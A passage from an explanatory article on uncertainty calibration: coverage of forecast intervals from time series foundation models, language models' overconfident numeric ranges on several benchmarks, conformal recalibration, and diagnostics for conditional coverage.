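Forecasts further ahead were less reliable. Some models predict only a limited number of steps at a time, so to go further they use their own predictions as data. In the simplest version, the model adds its median forecast to the series and forecasts again from there. For the price index above, a model that predicts 64 months at a time would treat its forecast for month 64 as a known value. Its 95% interval for month 65 would then be as narrow as an interval for next month and would cover only 19% of outcomes.

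Adler and colleagues tested two better ways of feeding a model's predictions back into it to forecast 256 steps. One continues the series separately from each predicted quantile, and the other continues 100 randomly drawn paths. Both still produced overconfident intervals, though the random paths did better, as did models that predicted more steps at a time. TiRex and YingLong, which can forecast 256 steps without reusing their predictions, tended to be better calibrated and showed no strong bias toward overconfidence or underconfidence.

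### Pooled, horizon-wise and quantile-conditioned calibration

Calibration error depends on what is averaged before the error is measured. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (November 2026) compares three versions of this error.

Take a shop that forecasts its sales for tomorrow and the day after. For each day, the model gives an upper limit that sales should stay below 90% of the time. Suppose we divide the forecasts for each day into two equal groups, according to whether the predicted limit was low or high:

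| Forecast for | Predicted limit | Sales at or below the limit (%) | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow | low | 96 | +6 |
| Tomorrow | high | 100 | +10 |
| The day after | low | 70 | −20 |
| The day after | high | 94 | +4 |

- **Pooled:** over all the forecasts, sales stay at or below the limit exactly 90% of the time, so the error is zero.
- **Horizon-wise:** the shares are 98% for tomorrow and 82% for the day after. Each is 8 points from 90%, so the average error is 8 points.
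- **Quantile-conditioned:** this version compares forecasts with similar predicted limits at the same horizon. The errors are 6, 10, 20 and 4 points, with an average of 10.

The pooled error is at most the horizon-wise error, which is at most the quantile-conditioned error, because fewer errors of opposite sign can cancel out at each step. The study averages these errors over the nine levels from 10% to 90%. It fits a curve that relates coverage to the predicted value instead of using two groups.

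### Fourteen models on 55 data sets

The researchers applied these measures to 14 foundation models and 55 data sets from GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark, counting the same data at different frequencies as separate data sets. The table shows eight of the models, with errors in percentage points. The last column gives the change in pooled error after recalibration, on the 42 data sets with enough forecasts to test it.

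| Model | Pooled error | Horizon-wise error | Quantile-conditioned error | Change in pooled error after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 5.0 | 8.0 | 11.6 | −16% |
| Chronos-Bolt-Base | 5.1 | 8.0 | 12.0 | −12% |
| Moirai-MoE-Base | 5.3 | 8.3 | 12.0 | −20% |
| TabPFN-TS | 6.3 | 8.7 | 12.0 | −21% |
| Chronos-2 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 12.3 | −40% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 7.4 | 10.1 | 12.5 | −51% |
| Chronos-T5-Base | 10.2 | 12.4 | 14.9 | −62% |
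| Sundial | 14.7 | 16.8 | 19.6 | −58% |

Sundial's errors are large on every measure, and its 80% intervals covered only 40% of outcomes. For the other models, the size of the error depends heavily on the measure. The horizon-wise error was larger than the pooled error for 98% of model–dataset pairs, by an average of 40%.

Moirai-Small's forecasts of hourly traffic speeds in Seattle are an extreme case. The pooled coverage error was only 0.8 points, but the horizon-wise error was 9.8 points, and coverage was off by as much as 38 points at some times of day. A driver planning a trip would face the error for the hour of travel rather than the average error.

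Errors in high and low predictions can also cancel out. When Chronos-T5-Small predicted traffic speeds in Seattle, 29% of them were above its 90% quantile, instead of 10%. Similar patterns appeared in other data, including quarterly M4 series, where forecasts tended to be too extreme in both directions.

Some of the increase from one column to the next is due to chance, because smaller groups give noisier estimates. The researchers estimated how much for the last step, from horizon-wise to quantile-conditioned error, by shuffling which series' hits and misses went with which predictions. After they subtracted this noise, only about a quarter to just over half of the increase remained, depending on the model. On data sets with at least 50 forecasts, this increase was still statistically significant for 69% of pairs, and the increase from pooled to horizon-wise error was significant for 86%.

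### Recalibrating on the past

The study also tested quantile recalibration, which relabels a model's percentiles to match past outcomes. The researchers fitted the correction on the earliest 20% of forecasts and tested it on the later ones. The error, measured separately at each forecast horizon, fell for 62% of model–dataset pairs, mostly where it had been large. For example, coverage of Chronos-2's 90% intervals for daily traffic in Seattle rose from 77% to 91%.

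Across the models, recalibration reduced the pooled error by 37%, the horizon-wise error by 19% and the quantile-conditioned error by 15%. It helped less with the two stricter measures because it made the same correction at every horizon. In the shop example, raising all the limits would improve those for the day after tomorrow but push tomorrow's limits, which are already too high, even higher. The researchers proved that no single correction can bring the horizon-wise error below half the original gap between it and the pooled error, which is 4 points in the example.

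When the researchers instead chose the calibration forecasts at random from the whole period, the pooled error fell by 67% and the horizon-wise error improved for 80% of pairs. A random split therefore makes recalibration look much more effective than it would be in use, when only past outcomes are available. Even the 37% may be slightly too high, because in 11 of the 42 data sets each series had only one forecast, so the researchers had to hold out random series instead of earlier dates.

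### How far the two studies disagree

The two studies' numbers differ less than their conclusions. Both tested TiRex and the base version of Chronos-Bolt. The calibration errors averaged 5.6 and 5.8 points over the six real data sets of Adler and colleagues, and the pooled errors in the later study were 5.0 and 5.1 points. Without the patents data, the earlier averages would be about 3 points. Whether these models count as well calibrated therefore depends partly on which data sets are considered typical and partly on the baselines they are compared with.

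Adler and colleagues combine all 64 horizons in their main measures, which could hide errors like those in the Seattle example. But they also plotted the error by horizon. For reviews, sales and crime, it stayed near or below 5 points even 64 steps ahead, so cancellation between horizons can't have hidden much there. They did not test whether coverage depended on the predicted value. They also did not include Sundial or Chronos-T5, so their finding that the models are not systematically overconfident doesn't extend to those two.

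Pooling over data sets can make the error smaller still. In *t0*, Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026) combined all of their t0-alpha model's forecasts on GIFT-Eval before comparing coverage with the nominal levels. The model's 80% intervals covered 78.4% of outcomes, and every quantile they checked was within 1.4 points of its nominal level. The pooled errors in the November study were much larger, at least 4.8 points for every model, but that study measured the error on each data set before averaging, so opposite errors on different data sets could not cancel.

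Both comparisons also focus on quantiles between 10% and 90%, so they provide little evidence about 95% intervals. Many models predict no quantiles outside that range. If a user requests a 1% or 99% quantile from t0-alpha's software, it returns the 10% or 90% quantile instead. A requested 98% interval therefore covered only 78.4% of outcomes, the same as the 80% interval. When Meyer and colleagues extrapolated the outer quantiles with a simple formula, coverage rose to 96.8%.

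## Do language models' stated ranges contain the true value as often as they claim?

In most tests, language models' stated ranges contain the true value less often than claimed. For models from 2024 to early 2026, the shortfall ranged from 11 to 86 percentage points. Among the newest models, GPT-6 Astra came close to its stated level in one test but fell short in another.

Most methods in the earlier sections learn from a table of similar cases. A general language model doesn't need one, because the user can type a question and ask for a lower and an upper bound at a stated confidence. One benchmark question was how large the world's silver supply deficit would be in 2025, in millions of ounces. A 90% range of 100 to 200 would have contained the answer, 117.6. Testers ask hundreds of such questions and count how many of the ranges contain the true value.

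### Three tests

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, introduced FermiEval, a benchmark of rough-estimation questions from the Science Olympiad, a school competition. One question asks how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. The model gives the limits of its range as whole powers of ten, and the recorded answer is also a power of ten (10¹³ for the pennies). The researchers gave 500 test questions to GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model, all inexpensive models from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models' 99% ranges contained the answer only 65% of the time.

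Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models from 2025 for 400 statistics about health, personality and jobs, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely high in conscientiousness. They chose statistics that don't appear verbatim in published sources and computed the true values from raw data. The models' 95% ranges contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings.

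QuantSightBench (Qin and Andriushchenko) tests eleven models on 1,000 forecasting questions based on news articles. The answers were due between September 2025 and January 2026, after the training data of all eleven models ended. The models could search about 320,000 earlier articles before giving a 90% range. Coverage ranged from 61.5% for DeepSeek v3.2 to 79.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with GPT-5.4 at 75.3% and Grok 4 at 76.4%. Even the best model missed about 21% of outcomes, about twice the 10% that a 90% range should miss.

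Some of these questions were easier than real forecasts. One was about the number of deaths in the Air India crash of June 2025, and another was about an annual climate finance commitment that governments had agreed to in 2024. News outlets had reported both answers before September 2025.

### Why the results differ so much

The questions must matter a great deal, because differences between the models can't explain the gap between these results. Claude Opus 4.5's 95% ranges contained 43% of the population statistics, but its 90% ranges contained between 65% and 73% of the QuantSightBench outcomes. GPT-5.2 covered only 20% of the population statistics, while GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, covered 59% of the FermiEval answers at the 95% level.

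FermiEval requires much less precision. A range from 10¹² to 10¹⁴ pennies spans a factor of 100, so it can contain the true value even if its upper limit is ten times too high. But a range of 30% to 35% misses a population statistic of 36%. QuantSightBench also requires precise numbers, but the models it tested had news articles to work from.

The wording of the questions may also have lowered coverage of the population statistics. In their example question, Hobor and colleagues ask for "a 95% confidence interval", which in a published survey usually reflects only sampling error. If 40% of 1,000 respondents smoke, for instance, that interval extends about 3 percentage points on either side. A model that imitates published intervals would leave out its own uncertainty about what the survey found, which is usually much larger. Hobor and colleagues did not compare wordings, so this is only a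 possible explanation. It would fit the results for Opus 4.5, whose estimates were typically off by about 23% of the true value.

### Model size, reasoning, search and magnitude

Larger models had better coverage. On the population statistics, Opus 4.5's ranges contained the true value 43% of the time, compared with 10% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Companies don't publish the sizes of these models, so the comparison relies on each model's place in its company's product line. In QuantSightBench, newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company. One likely reason is that more capable models make smaller errors, so a range of the same width contains the answer more often.

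The studies' results conflict on reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Qin and Andriushchenko tested it on four models, giving them a short background text instead of search. The table shows the percentage of the models' 90% ranges that contained the true value.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1 | 78.4 | 76.0 |
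| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4 | 69.7 | 72.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9 | 71.4 | 72.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1 | – | 65.0 |

They conclude that more effort generally helps, but each figure has a standard error of about 1.4 points if it comes from all 1,000 questions, and only the seven-point gain for Opus 4.5 is clearly larger than chance would produce. Hobor and colleagues found no significant change in coverage across their reasoning models combined, although the ranges became wider relative to the estimates.

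The pooled result could hide some improvement, because several models answered more questions at higher effort. DeepSeek's reasoning model gave no usable answer to 89% of questions at low effort but answered all of them at high effort, so its high-effort results probably include harder questions. Opus 4.5 answered at least 98% of questions at every setting, with about the same accuracy, so a change in which questions it answered can't explain its result.

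More likely, extra reasoning helps a model use the evidence it is given but can't supply a statistic it never learned. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) also tested models on estimates from memory. Six models stated distributions that were only about as informative as five random samples from the data. According to Hobor and colleagues, reasoning effort made little difference in that test either.

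In QuantSightBench, search raised coverage most for two weaker models, DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-4.7. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5 had slightly lower coverage with search (74.6% and 68.0%) than with the background text at any effort level. Coverage was about 86% on questions where models searched once and 65% where they searched five times, probably because they searched more on harder questions.

Web search sometimes made estimates worse in a small experiment by Hobor and colleagues, which used 25 questions from each of their four data sets. The median error rose by 140% for Sonnet 4.5 and by 77% for Gemini 3 Pro. It roughly halved for GPT-5.2, but this could have been chance. The experiment didn't measure coverage, so the effect of search on the ranges is unknown.

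Models' ranges also seem to contain the true value less often when that value is large. In QuantSightBench, most models' ranges contained over 80% of answers between 1 and 10 but less than 65% of those above 100,000. Grouping questions by their true answers probably exaggerates this pattern. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster misses some outcomes because they turn out unexpectedly large, and those misses end up in the groups with larger answers. Grouping by the predicted value would avoid this.

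The models' estimates of population statistics are more clearly biased in one direction. On questions from a US health survey, their median estimate was 18%, while the median true value was 40%. A narrow range around an estimate that is much too low will miss the true value even if the model widens it a little.

### Why the ranges are too narrow

The most puzzling result from FermiEval is that coverage hardly changed with the stated confidence. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the answer 63% of the time at the 90% level and 64% at the 99% level. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model acts as if it could see only part of its own distribution of possible answers. On each attempt, it sees a random slice that holds a share β of the total probability. It then gives correct limits for that slice, as if the rest did not exist. If the full distribution is right, then

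coverage = β × (1 − α).

Coverage can't exceed β, however high the stated confidence. The table compares GPT-4o-mini's results with this formula for β = 0.65, a value chosen here to fit those results. The next column shows what coverage would be if errors were normally distributed and every range had 55% of the correct width. All figures are percentages.

| Stated confidence | Observed coverage | Slice explanation | Ranges at 55% of correct width | Ranges from answer probabilities |
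|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 63 | 59 | 63 | 85 |
| 95 | 59 | 62 | 72 | 89 |
| 99 | 64 | 64 | 84 | 90 |

Each observed figure has a standard error of about two points, so the slice explanation fits much better than the explanation that the ranges are uniformly narrow. But coverage would also be flat if the stated confidence had no effect on a model's ranges.

Asking the same question many times could help separate these explanations. If each answer draws on a different slice of the model's distribution, the limits should vary widely. For 90% ranges with β = 0.65, the lower limits would spread evenly between about the 3rd and 38th percentiles of the full distribution, and 5% would lie below its 5th percentile. The 5th percentile of many lower limits would therefore recover the correct lower limit, and the same applies to the upper limit. Epstein and colleagues proved this but did not test it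 on a model.

The last column of the table gives some direct support to their explanation. When a language model writes an answer, it computes a probability for each possible next piece of text. The researchers took GPT-4o-mini's probabilities for the different powers of ten and added up the most probable ones until their total reached the stated confidence level. The resulting ranges had much better coverage, so the probabilities contained uncertainty that was missing from the model's stated ranges. But their interval score at the 90% level was worse (33 against 28), and at the 99% level they still missed 10% of answers.

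These probabilities can also be overconfident. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested one model on scenarios with and without enough information. When information was missing, the model wrongly expressed certainty in 80% of cases if asked for a number and 14% if asked for words. Its underlying probabilities showed the same overconfidence.

Another possible cause is that a model usually follows a single line of reasoning. To count the pennies, it might assume an area for Pennsylvania and a size for a penny, then divide. Its range may allow for rounding but not for a wrong assumption at the start. Epstein and colleagues argue that combining several independent lines of reasoning would restore some of the missing uncertainty. A model may also be more confident in an answer because it produced it, as *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026)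 found in multiple-choice tests. Training may add to the problem. *Position* (2026) cites studies in which reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, made the model's confidence less accurate.

Newer models do respond to the stated level. In QuantSightBench, GPT-5.1, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave wider ranges as the level rose from 80% to 95%, but their coverage fell further short of it. This is consistent with the slice explanation. With β = 0.8, coverage would rise from 64% to 76%, while the shortfall would grow from 16 to 19 points. Coverage was higher when the prompt asked for a 90% range instead of leaving the confidence open, rising from 68% to 75% for GPT-5.4 and from 67% to 74% for Opus 4.6.

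### A comparison with people

People are also overconfident, especially about hard questions, but they are often underconfident about easy ones. Psychologists have known about this pattern, called the hard–easy effect, since the 1970s. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues found the same effect in eleven language models released up to 2025 (*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, 2026).

One of their tests, LifeEval, fixes the width of the range and asks for its probability instead. The prompt gives a person's sex and current age, and the model guesses their age at death and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the correct probability. For the one-year range, the models' average confidence was 34%, but the true probability was 10%. For easier questions with wider ranges, they tended to be underconfident.

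Michael and colleagues explain that this pattern can arise without any motive to appear certain. If confidence is only a rough signal of accuracy, it falls too little when questions get harder and rises too little when they get easier. The pattern was much stronger in ordinary chat models than in reasoning models. Across all the LifeEval questions, chat models' average confidence was 67%, while the true probability averaged 53%. For reasoning models, both averages were 54%.

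The format of the question affects people too. According to *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), a 2010 study by Haran and colleagues found that people were less overconfident when they assigned probabilities to every part of the range of possible values. Reading GPT-4o-mini's probabilities for each power of ten is similar, and it also improved coverage.

### Recalibrating stated ranges

Conformal prediction can adjust a language model's ranges as it can any other model's. Epstein and colleagues calibrated the ranges on 500 further questions with known answers, which brought coverage close to the stated level for all three models. The average interval score fell by 25% at the 90% level and by 59% at the 99% level. These improvements were so large partly because the original ranges had missed by a lot. If the scores are in powers of ten, like the answers, GPT-4o-mini's 99% ranges missed by about three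 powers of ten on average when they did not contain the answer.

Hobor and colleagues had far less calibration data. They calibrated each combination of model, effort level and data set separately, using 30% of its answers, so at most 30 questions. They divided each error by the width of the model's stated range, then found a multiplier q from these scores in the usual way. The new range was

estimate ± q × (width of the stated range).

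This brought coverage close to 95% for most combinations, but it made the ranges very wide. Each new range extends on both sides of the estimate by the original range's width times a multiplier, which was usually between 2 and 5. The new ranges were therefore usually 4 to 10 times as wide as the originals, although the paper states 2 to 5 times. For example, if a model estimates 35% with a range of 30% to 40%, a multiplier of 3 gives a new range of 5% to 65%.

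So few calibration questions also make the correction unstable. With 30 questions and a 95% level, q is the largest of the 30 scores, so one unusual error sets the width of every new range. Hobor and colleagues recommend at least 15 questions, but a finite 95% range with the conformal guarantee requires at least 19. The calibration questions must also resemble the new ones. A health agency that needs hundreds of similar statistics could collect such a set, but someone with a single question about silver probably could not.

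### Results from newer models

The best results so far come from predictions of economics experiments. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the registered plans of trials and asked for 80% ranges for the results. The full set has 1,459 questions from 36 papers first released in 2026, and each model answered only questions from papers released after its training data ended. The ranges from GPT-5.1, a 2025 model, contained 65.3% of results. Those from the 2026 models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra) contained between 74.7% and 82.9%.

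This is a clear improvement on GPT-5.1, but 36 papers provide limited evidence because results from the same trial are related. If the ranges for each paper either all contained the true values or all missed them, the standard error at 80% coverage would be about 7 percentage points for 36 papers, and 9 points for the 21 papers available for GPT-6 Astra. The true shortfall could therefore be several points.

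Better models can't be the whole explanation either. Opus 4.6's 80% ranges contained at least 74.7% of the trial results, but its 90% ranges contained only 73.6% of the QuantSightBench outcomes. The prompts may have helped, because Vivalt told the models to allow for both uncertainty about the true effect and sampling variation in the trial. Most effects are also fairly small, which makes it easier to choose a sensible width. The ranges were still informative, since errors were generally larger when the ranges were wider.

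GPT-6 Astra did less well when it had to calculate its intervals from data. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) gave twelve models simulated data sets and tools to analyse them with code. Some tasks required a 95% interval for the effect of one variable on another. Every model's intervals, including those of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, contained the true effect less than 95% of the time, although the two exams had only 7 and 34 such tasks. About three quarters of the intervals that missed were centred correctly but too narrow.

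On the harder exam, GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate on questions with a right or wrong answer but came fourth overall because its intervals were weak. Many tasks replaced important variables with noisy measurements, from which the model had to reconstruct the originals. Standard formulas for sampling error treat the reconstructed values as exact, which may be one reason the intervals were too narrow.

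## What can correct average coverage hide?

Intervals can have exactly the right average coverage and still be too wide or too narrow for almost every case. Sluijterman and colleagues use simulated data in which this happens easily. The input x is spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 + x², which grows from 0.1 in the middle to 0.35 at the ends.

Suppose a model predicts the true function perfectly but gives every case an interval of the same width. For 90% average coverage, the intervals have to extend about 0.32 on either side of the prediction. They cover almost 100% of outcomes in the middle of the range and about 64% at the ends. Coverage is exactly 90% at only two values of x, near −0.31 and 0.31. An ordinary coverage test would give 90% and would not show this variation.

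Correct coverage can also hide a wrong split between noise and model uncertainty. In the earlier example, the noise in flat prices had a standard deviation of 0.5 million kroner and the model error 0.3 million, for a total of 0.58 million. A method that swapped the two figures would give the same intervals, so no test set could reveal the mistake. The mistake would still matter to a bank deciding whether to buy ten times as many sales records. If the variance of the model error falls in proportion to the amount of data, the typical error would drop only to 0.51 million, but a bank relying on the swapped figures would expect 0.34 million. The split also matters in an example from Sluijterman and colleagues, where a physicist with noisy measurements cares about the true function rather than the next measurement.

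### Errors that many cases share

Suppose we did know the true function, and could count how often a method's confidence intervals contained it. The count from one data set would still tell us very little. Sluijterman and colleagues show why with the simplest possible model:

y = ax + noise.

The training data give an estimate â and a 95% confidence interval for a, from â − m to â + m. For a test case with nonzero x, the interval for the true function has endpoints (â − m)x and (â + m)x, so it contains ax exactly when the interval for a contains a. On any one data set, the intervals therefore contain the true function either for every test case or for none, and testing more than one case adds no information. For a perfect 95% method, coverage is 1 on 95% of data sets and 0 on the other 5%.

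A neural network's errors on different inputs are less correlated, because different inputs depend more heavily on different weights. Noise also differs from case to case, so prediction intervals that mostly reflect noise can have close to the stated coverage on a single test set. But a large shared error can still change the coverage. In the flat-price example, a correct 95% interval extends 1.14 million either side of the valuation. The same correct procedure could produce a model that values every flat 0.6 million too low, in which case the intervals would cover only 86% of prices, or a model with no error, in which case they would cover 98%.

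### Testing on simulated data

Sluijterman and colleagues propose testing methods on data with a known true function f(x) and noise level σ(x):

1. Draw outcomes for the training and test cases from f(x) and σ(x).
2. Train the model and compute an interval from l to u for each test case.
3. Compute the exact probability that a new outcome for that case would fall inside. For normal noise, this is Φ((u − f(x))/σ(x)) − Φ((l − f(x))/σ(x)).
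4. Repeat with new outcomes, for example 100 times, and average the probabilities for each test case.

The result is a separate coverage figure for every test case. The researchers summarise these figures with a Brier score, the average squared distance from the nominal level, which has two parts:

Brier score = (average coverage − nominal level)² + variance of coverage between cases.

An ordinary coverage test measures only the first part.

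One experiment compared dropout with the bootstrap, which trains 50 networks on random resamples of the training data and uses the spread of their predictions as model uncertainty. Both methods assumed the same noise for all inputs. When the noise varied, the bootstrap's 90% intervals covered 86% of outcomes on average and dropout's covered 83%, so the bootstrap looked slightly better. But the bootstrap's coverage for individual inputs was typically about 10 percentage points away from 90%, compared with about 7 for dropout (Brier scores of 0.011 and 0.005). The bootstrap's coverage was too high for some inputs and too low for others, while dropout's was more evenly low.

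In another simulation, few training cases fell in the middle of the range. The 80% intervals covered 83% of outcomes for dropout and 87% for the bootstrap, so dropout looked better this time. However, its confidence intervals for the true function were narrower where data were scarce, when they should have been wider. Someone who chose dropout for its coverage could not have relied on its model uncertainty to detect unfamiliar inputs.

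For a more realistic test, the researchers simulated house prices based on the Boston Housing data. They fitted a random forest to the real prices and treated its predictions as the true function. They then fitted a second forest to the squared errors to set the noise variance. In most simulations, the average coverage of the 80% intervals was slightly above 80%. For almost every house, though, the intervals were too wide or too narrow. Based on the Brier scores, coverage for individual houses typically differed from 80% by 18 percentage points with the bootstrap and 17 with dropout.

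The main weakness of this approach is that the results come from simulated houses. The forests used shallow trees, so the "true" prices change in steps, and the noise is exactly normal. A method that fits steps poorly might do better on real prices. The test also requires training every method 100 times. It is useful for finding faults in a method, but a method that does well on it may do worse on the real data.

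### Why no method can guarantee conditional coverage

With real data, nobody knows the true function or the noise. Conformal prediction can still guarantee the right coverage on average, but Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, and Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, proved that no useful method can guarantee it for every kind of case.

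Suppose a method has at least 1 − α coverage at almost every value of the features, whatever the distribution of the data. Under Vovk's theorem, its prediction range then has infinite length with probability at least 1 − α at almost every feature value that has zero probability of occurring exactly, as is the case for continuous measurements. In classification, the prediction set must include each class with probability at least 1 − α at such values. A 90% set for ImageNet's 1,000 classes would therefore contain at least 900 of them on average.

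The proof relies on the fact that a finite data set can't rule out unusual prices in a very small region. Suppose a bank has data on 10,000 sales and wants a 90% interval for a flat with features x. Some region around x is so small that only one flat in ten million falls inside it. The chance that the bank's data include such a flat is about 0.1%. Now suppose an altered market is identical except inside this region, where prices are spread evenly over a range of length L. Data from the two markets look the same about 99.9% of the time, so the method must give nearly the same intervals in both. In the altered market, the interval has to contain about 90% of that range on average. The method must therefore give a similarly long interval in the real market, where prices inside the region are ordinary. L can be as large as we like, so the interval's expected length has no upper limit.

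The argument fails if the same feature values recur often, because the method can then calibrate on those cases alone. It also fails if we rule out some distributions in advance. Vovk notes that useful intervals with conditional coverage exist for linear models with normal noise, and the textbook regression interval from earlier is an example. Most practical methods rely on the weaker assumption that similar cases have similar errors. This is often reasonable, but their conditional coverage depends on how well it holds.

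*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* examines a weaker guarantee, that coverage is at least 1 − α in every subgroup that makes up at least a share δ of all cases. A crude way to achieve this is to raise the overall level to 1 − αδ. For 95% coverage in every subgroup of at least 10%, the overall level would have to be 99.5%. Even if all the misses fell in one such subgroup, they would affect at most 0.5/10, or 5%, of its members. For normal errors, the intervals would be 43% wider than at an overall level of 95%, and conformal prediction would need at least 199 calibration cases. The paper proves that no method can guarantee this kind of coverage with intervals essentially narrower than those of the crude solution.

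Coverage can be guaranteed for each group in a limited list. Vovk's method calibrates each group separately, which would prevent the failure in his example, where a 95% method misses 10% of outcomes for men and none for women. If groups overlap, *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* proposes giving each case the widest interval that any of its groups requires. Lei and Wasserman divide the feature space into small cells and require the stated coverage in each one. Smaller cells bring this closer to full conditional coverage, but the number of cells grows quickly. Dividing three features into ten ranges each makes 1,000 cells, and finite 90% intervals in all of them would require at least 9,000 calibration cases.

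### Coverage by group and by slab

Since conditional coverage can't be guaranteed, testers try to measure how far a method is from it. The main difficulty, according to *Colorful Pinball* (Chen and Li, 2026), is that each set of features usually has only one outcome, so the tester observes a single hit or miss and not a probability. Any measure therefore has to combine results from different cases.

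The most common measure is the coverage gap, used earlier for image classes, which is the average distance between each group's coverage and the nominal level. In regression, the groups can be known categories, such as city districts, or clusters of cases with similar features. Clusters work badly if coverage depends on one feature out of many, because each cluster then mixes well-covered and badly covered cases.

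To measure worst-slab coverage, the tester searches for a group with low coverage instead of choosing the groups in advance. A slab contains all the cases for which some weighted sum of the features lies between two limits. For flats, a slab might contain those whose floor area minus five times the building's age falls in a certain range. The tester tries many random sets of weights and reports the lowest coverage found in any slab that holds at least, say, 10% of the test cases.

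Worst-slab coverage is the lowest of many noisy estimates, so it will be low even when coverage is perfect. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* confirms this with simulated hits and misses unrelated to the features. Worst-slab coverage was still below the nominal level, and it fell further as the number of features grew. Choosing the slab on half of the test cases and measuring its coverage on the other half would remove this bias but leave fewer cases for each step.

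### Predicting which cases the intervals will miss

The same paper introduces a measure called the excess risk of the target coverage, or ERT. Score each test case z = 1 if its interval contains the outcome and z = 0 if it doesn't, then train a classifier to predict z from the features. If the intervals have correct conditional coverage, the features are no help, and the best prediction is 1 − α for every case. If a classifier can do better than that, coverage must be wrong for some kinds of case. The measure is

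ERT = (average loss from always predicting 1 − α) − (average loss of the classifier).

The loss can be any "proper" one, which means that the expected loss is lowest when the prediction equals the true probability. With the version that the researchers recommend, the formula reduces to

ERT = average of s × (z − (1 − α)),

where s is +1 if the classifier predicts coverage above the nominal level for that case and −1 if it predicts coverage below it.

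In the earlier example, 95% intervals cover 100% of modern flats and 90% of older ones. A good classifier gives s = +1 to the modern flats, whose average contribution is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. It gives s = −1 to the older flats, whose average contribution is −(0.90 − 0.95), also 0.05. The ERT is therefore 5 percentage points, which equals the average distance between true conditional coverage and 95%.

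A worse classifier gives a lower figure. If it put a quarter of each kind of flat on the wrong side, their contributions would change sign and the ERT would be 0.75 × 5 − 0.25 × 5 = 2.5 points. Apart from sampling error, the ERT is a lower bound on the real amount of miscoverage, because no classifier can have a smaller expected loss than the true probabilities. A clearly positive value is therefore evidence of a fault, but a value near zero may only mean that the classifier was too weak to find one. The tester has to score each case with a classifier trained on other cases, usually by five-fold cross-validation. Otherwise the classifier could memorise chance misses and the bound would no longer hold.

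The researchers compared the measures on simulated data with eight features, only one of which affected the noise. They tested constant-width 90% intervals and ideal intervals based on the true distribution, using 1,500 test cases. All figures are in per cent or percentage points.

| Measure | Constant-width intervals | Ideal intervals |
|---|---|---|
| True average distance from 90% | 9.8 | 0 |
| ERT | 9.1 | −0.5 |
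| Coverage gap between clusters | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Lowest coverage in any cluster | 86.8 | 88.1 |
| Worst-slab coverage | 74.0 | 79.0 |

Only the ERT clearly separated the ideal intervals from the constant-width ones. The clusters hardly differed in the one feature that mattered, so the gap in coverage between them was mostly due to chance, even for the constant-width intervals. Worst-slab coverage made the ideal intervals look almost as bad as the constant-width ones, and it was still misleading with 50,000 test cases.

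This simulation suits a classifier because seven of the eight features are irrelevant. The gain on real data was smaller but still large. Across eight tabular data sets and various test sizes, predicting misses from clusters recovered an average of 34% of the highest ERT found. LightGBM, a boosted-tree method, recovered 69%, and the tabular foundation model TabICL recovered 73%. The researchers recommend LightGBM, which took 2.4 seconds per 1,000 cases on an ordinary processor.

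### Conditional coverage and width

*Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* also ranks 13 conformal methods at the 90% level. The table shows results for six of them, averaged over the six data sets with a single outcome. Widths are relative to those of constant-width intervals on the same data set.

| Method | ERT (points) | Relative width |
|---|---|---|
| Constant width | 7.2 | 100% |
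| Smallest average volume (MVCS) | 5.7 | 93% |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 5.4 | 97% |
| Highest predicted density (DR-CP) | 4.4 | 90% |
| Ranked distance to simulated outcomes (C-PCP) | 3.7 | 129% |
| Errors scaled by estimated difficulty | 2.8 | 99% |

C-PCP simulates possible outcomes from the model and measures the distance from the real outcome to the nearest simulated one. It then ranks this distance among the distances for other simulated outcomes, which makes the scores of easy and hard cases comparable. This improved conditional coverage but made the intervals considerably wider. On data sets with several outcomes, C-PCP had some of the best conditional coverage and some of the largest regions. The researchers conclude that better conditional coverage often requires larger sets.

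But a lower ERT doesn't always require wider intervals. Dividing errors by an estimate of each case's difficulty gave the lowest average ERT of all 13 methods, with intervals about as wide as the constant-width ones. It wasn't the best method on every data set, and differences of less than a point may be due to chance, but its improvement over the constant-width method is much larger.

A method that minimises the size of its prediction region can damage conditional coverage. Lei and Wasserman give an example in which x and y are independent and both standard normal. Because x doesn't help predict y, the sensible 90% interval for y is always −1.64 to 1.64. But the smallest region of the plane that contains 90% of cases is a disc of radius about 2.15. At x = 0, the disc's interval covers 97% of outcomes. At x = 2, it covers only 56%, and beyond 2.15 the interval is empty.

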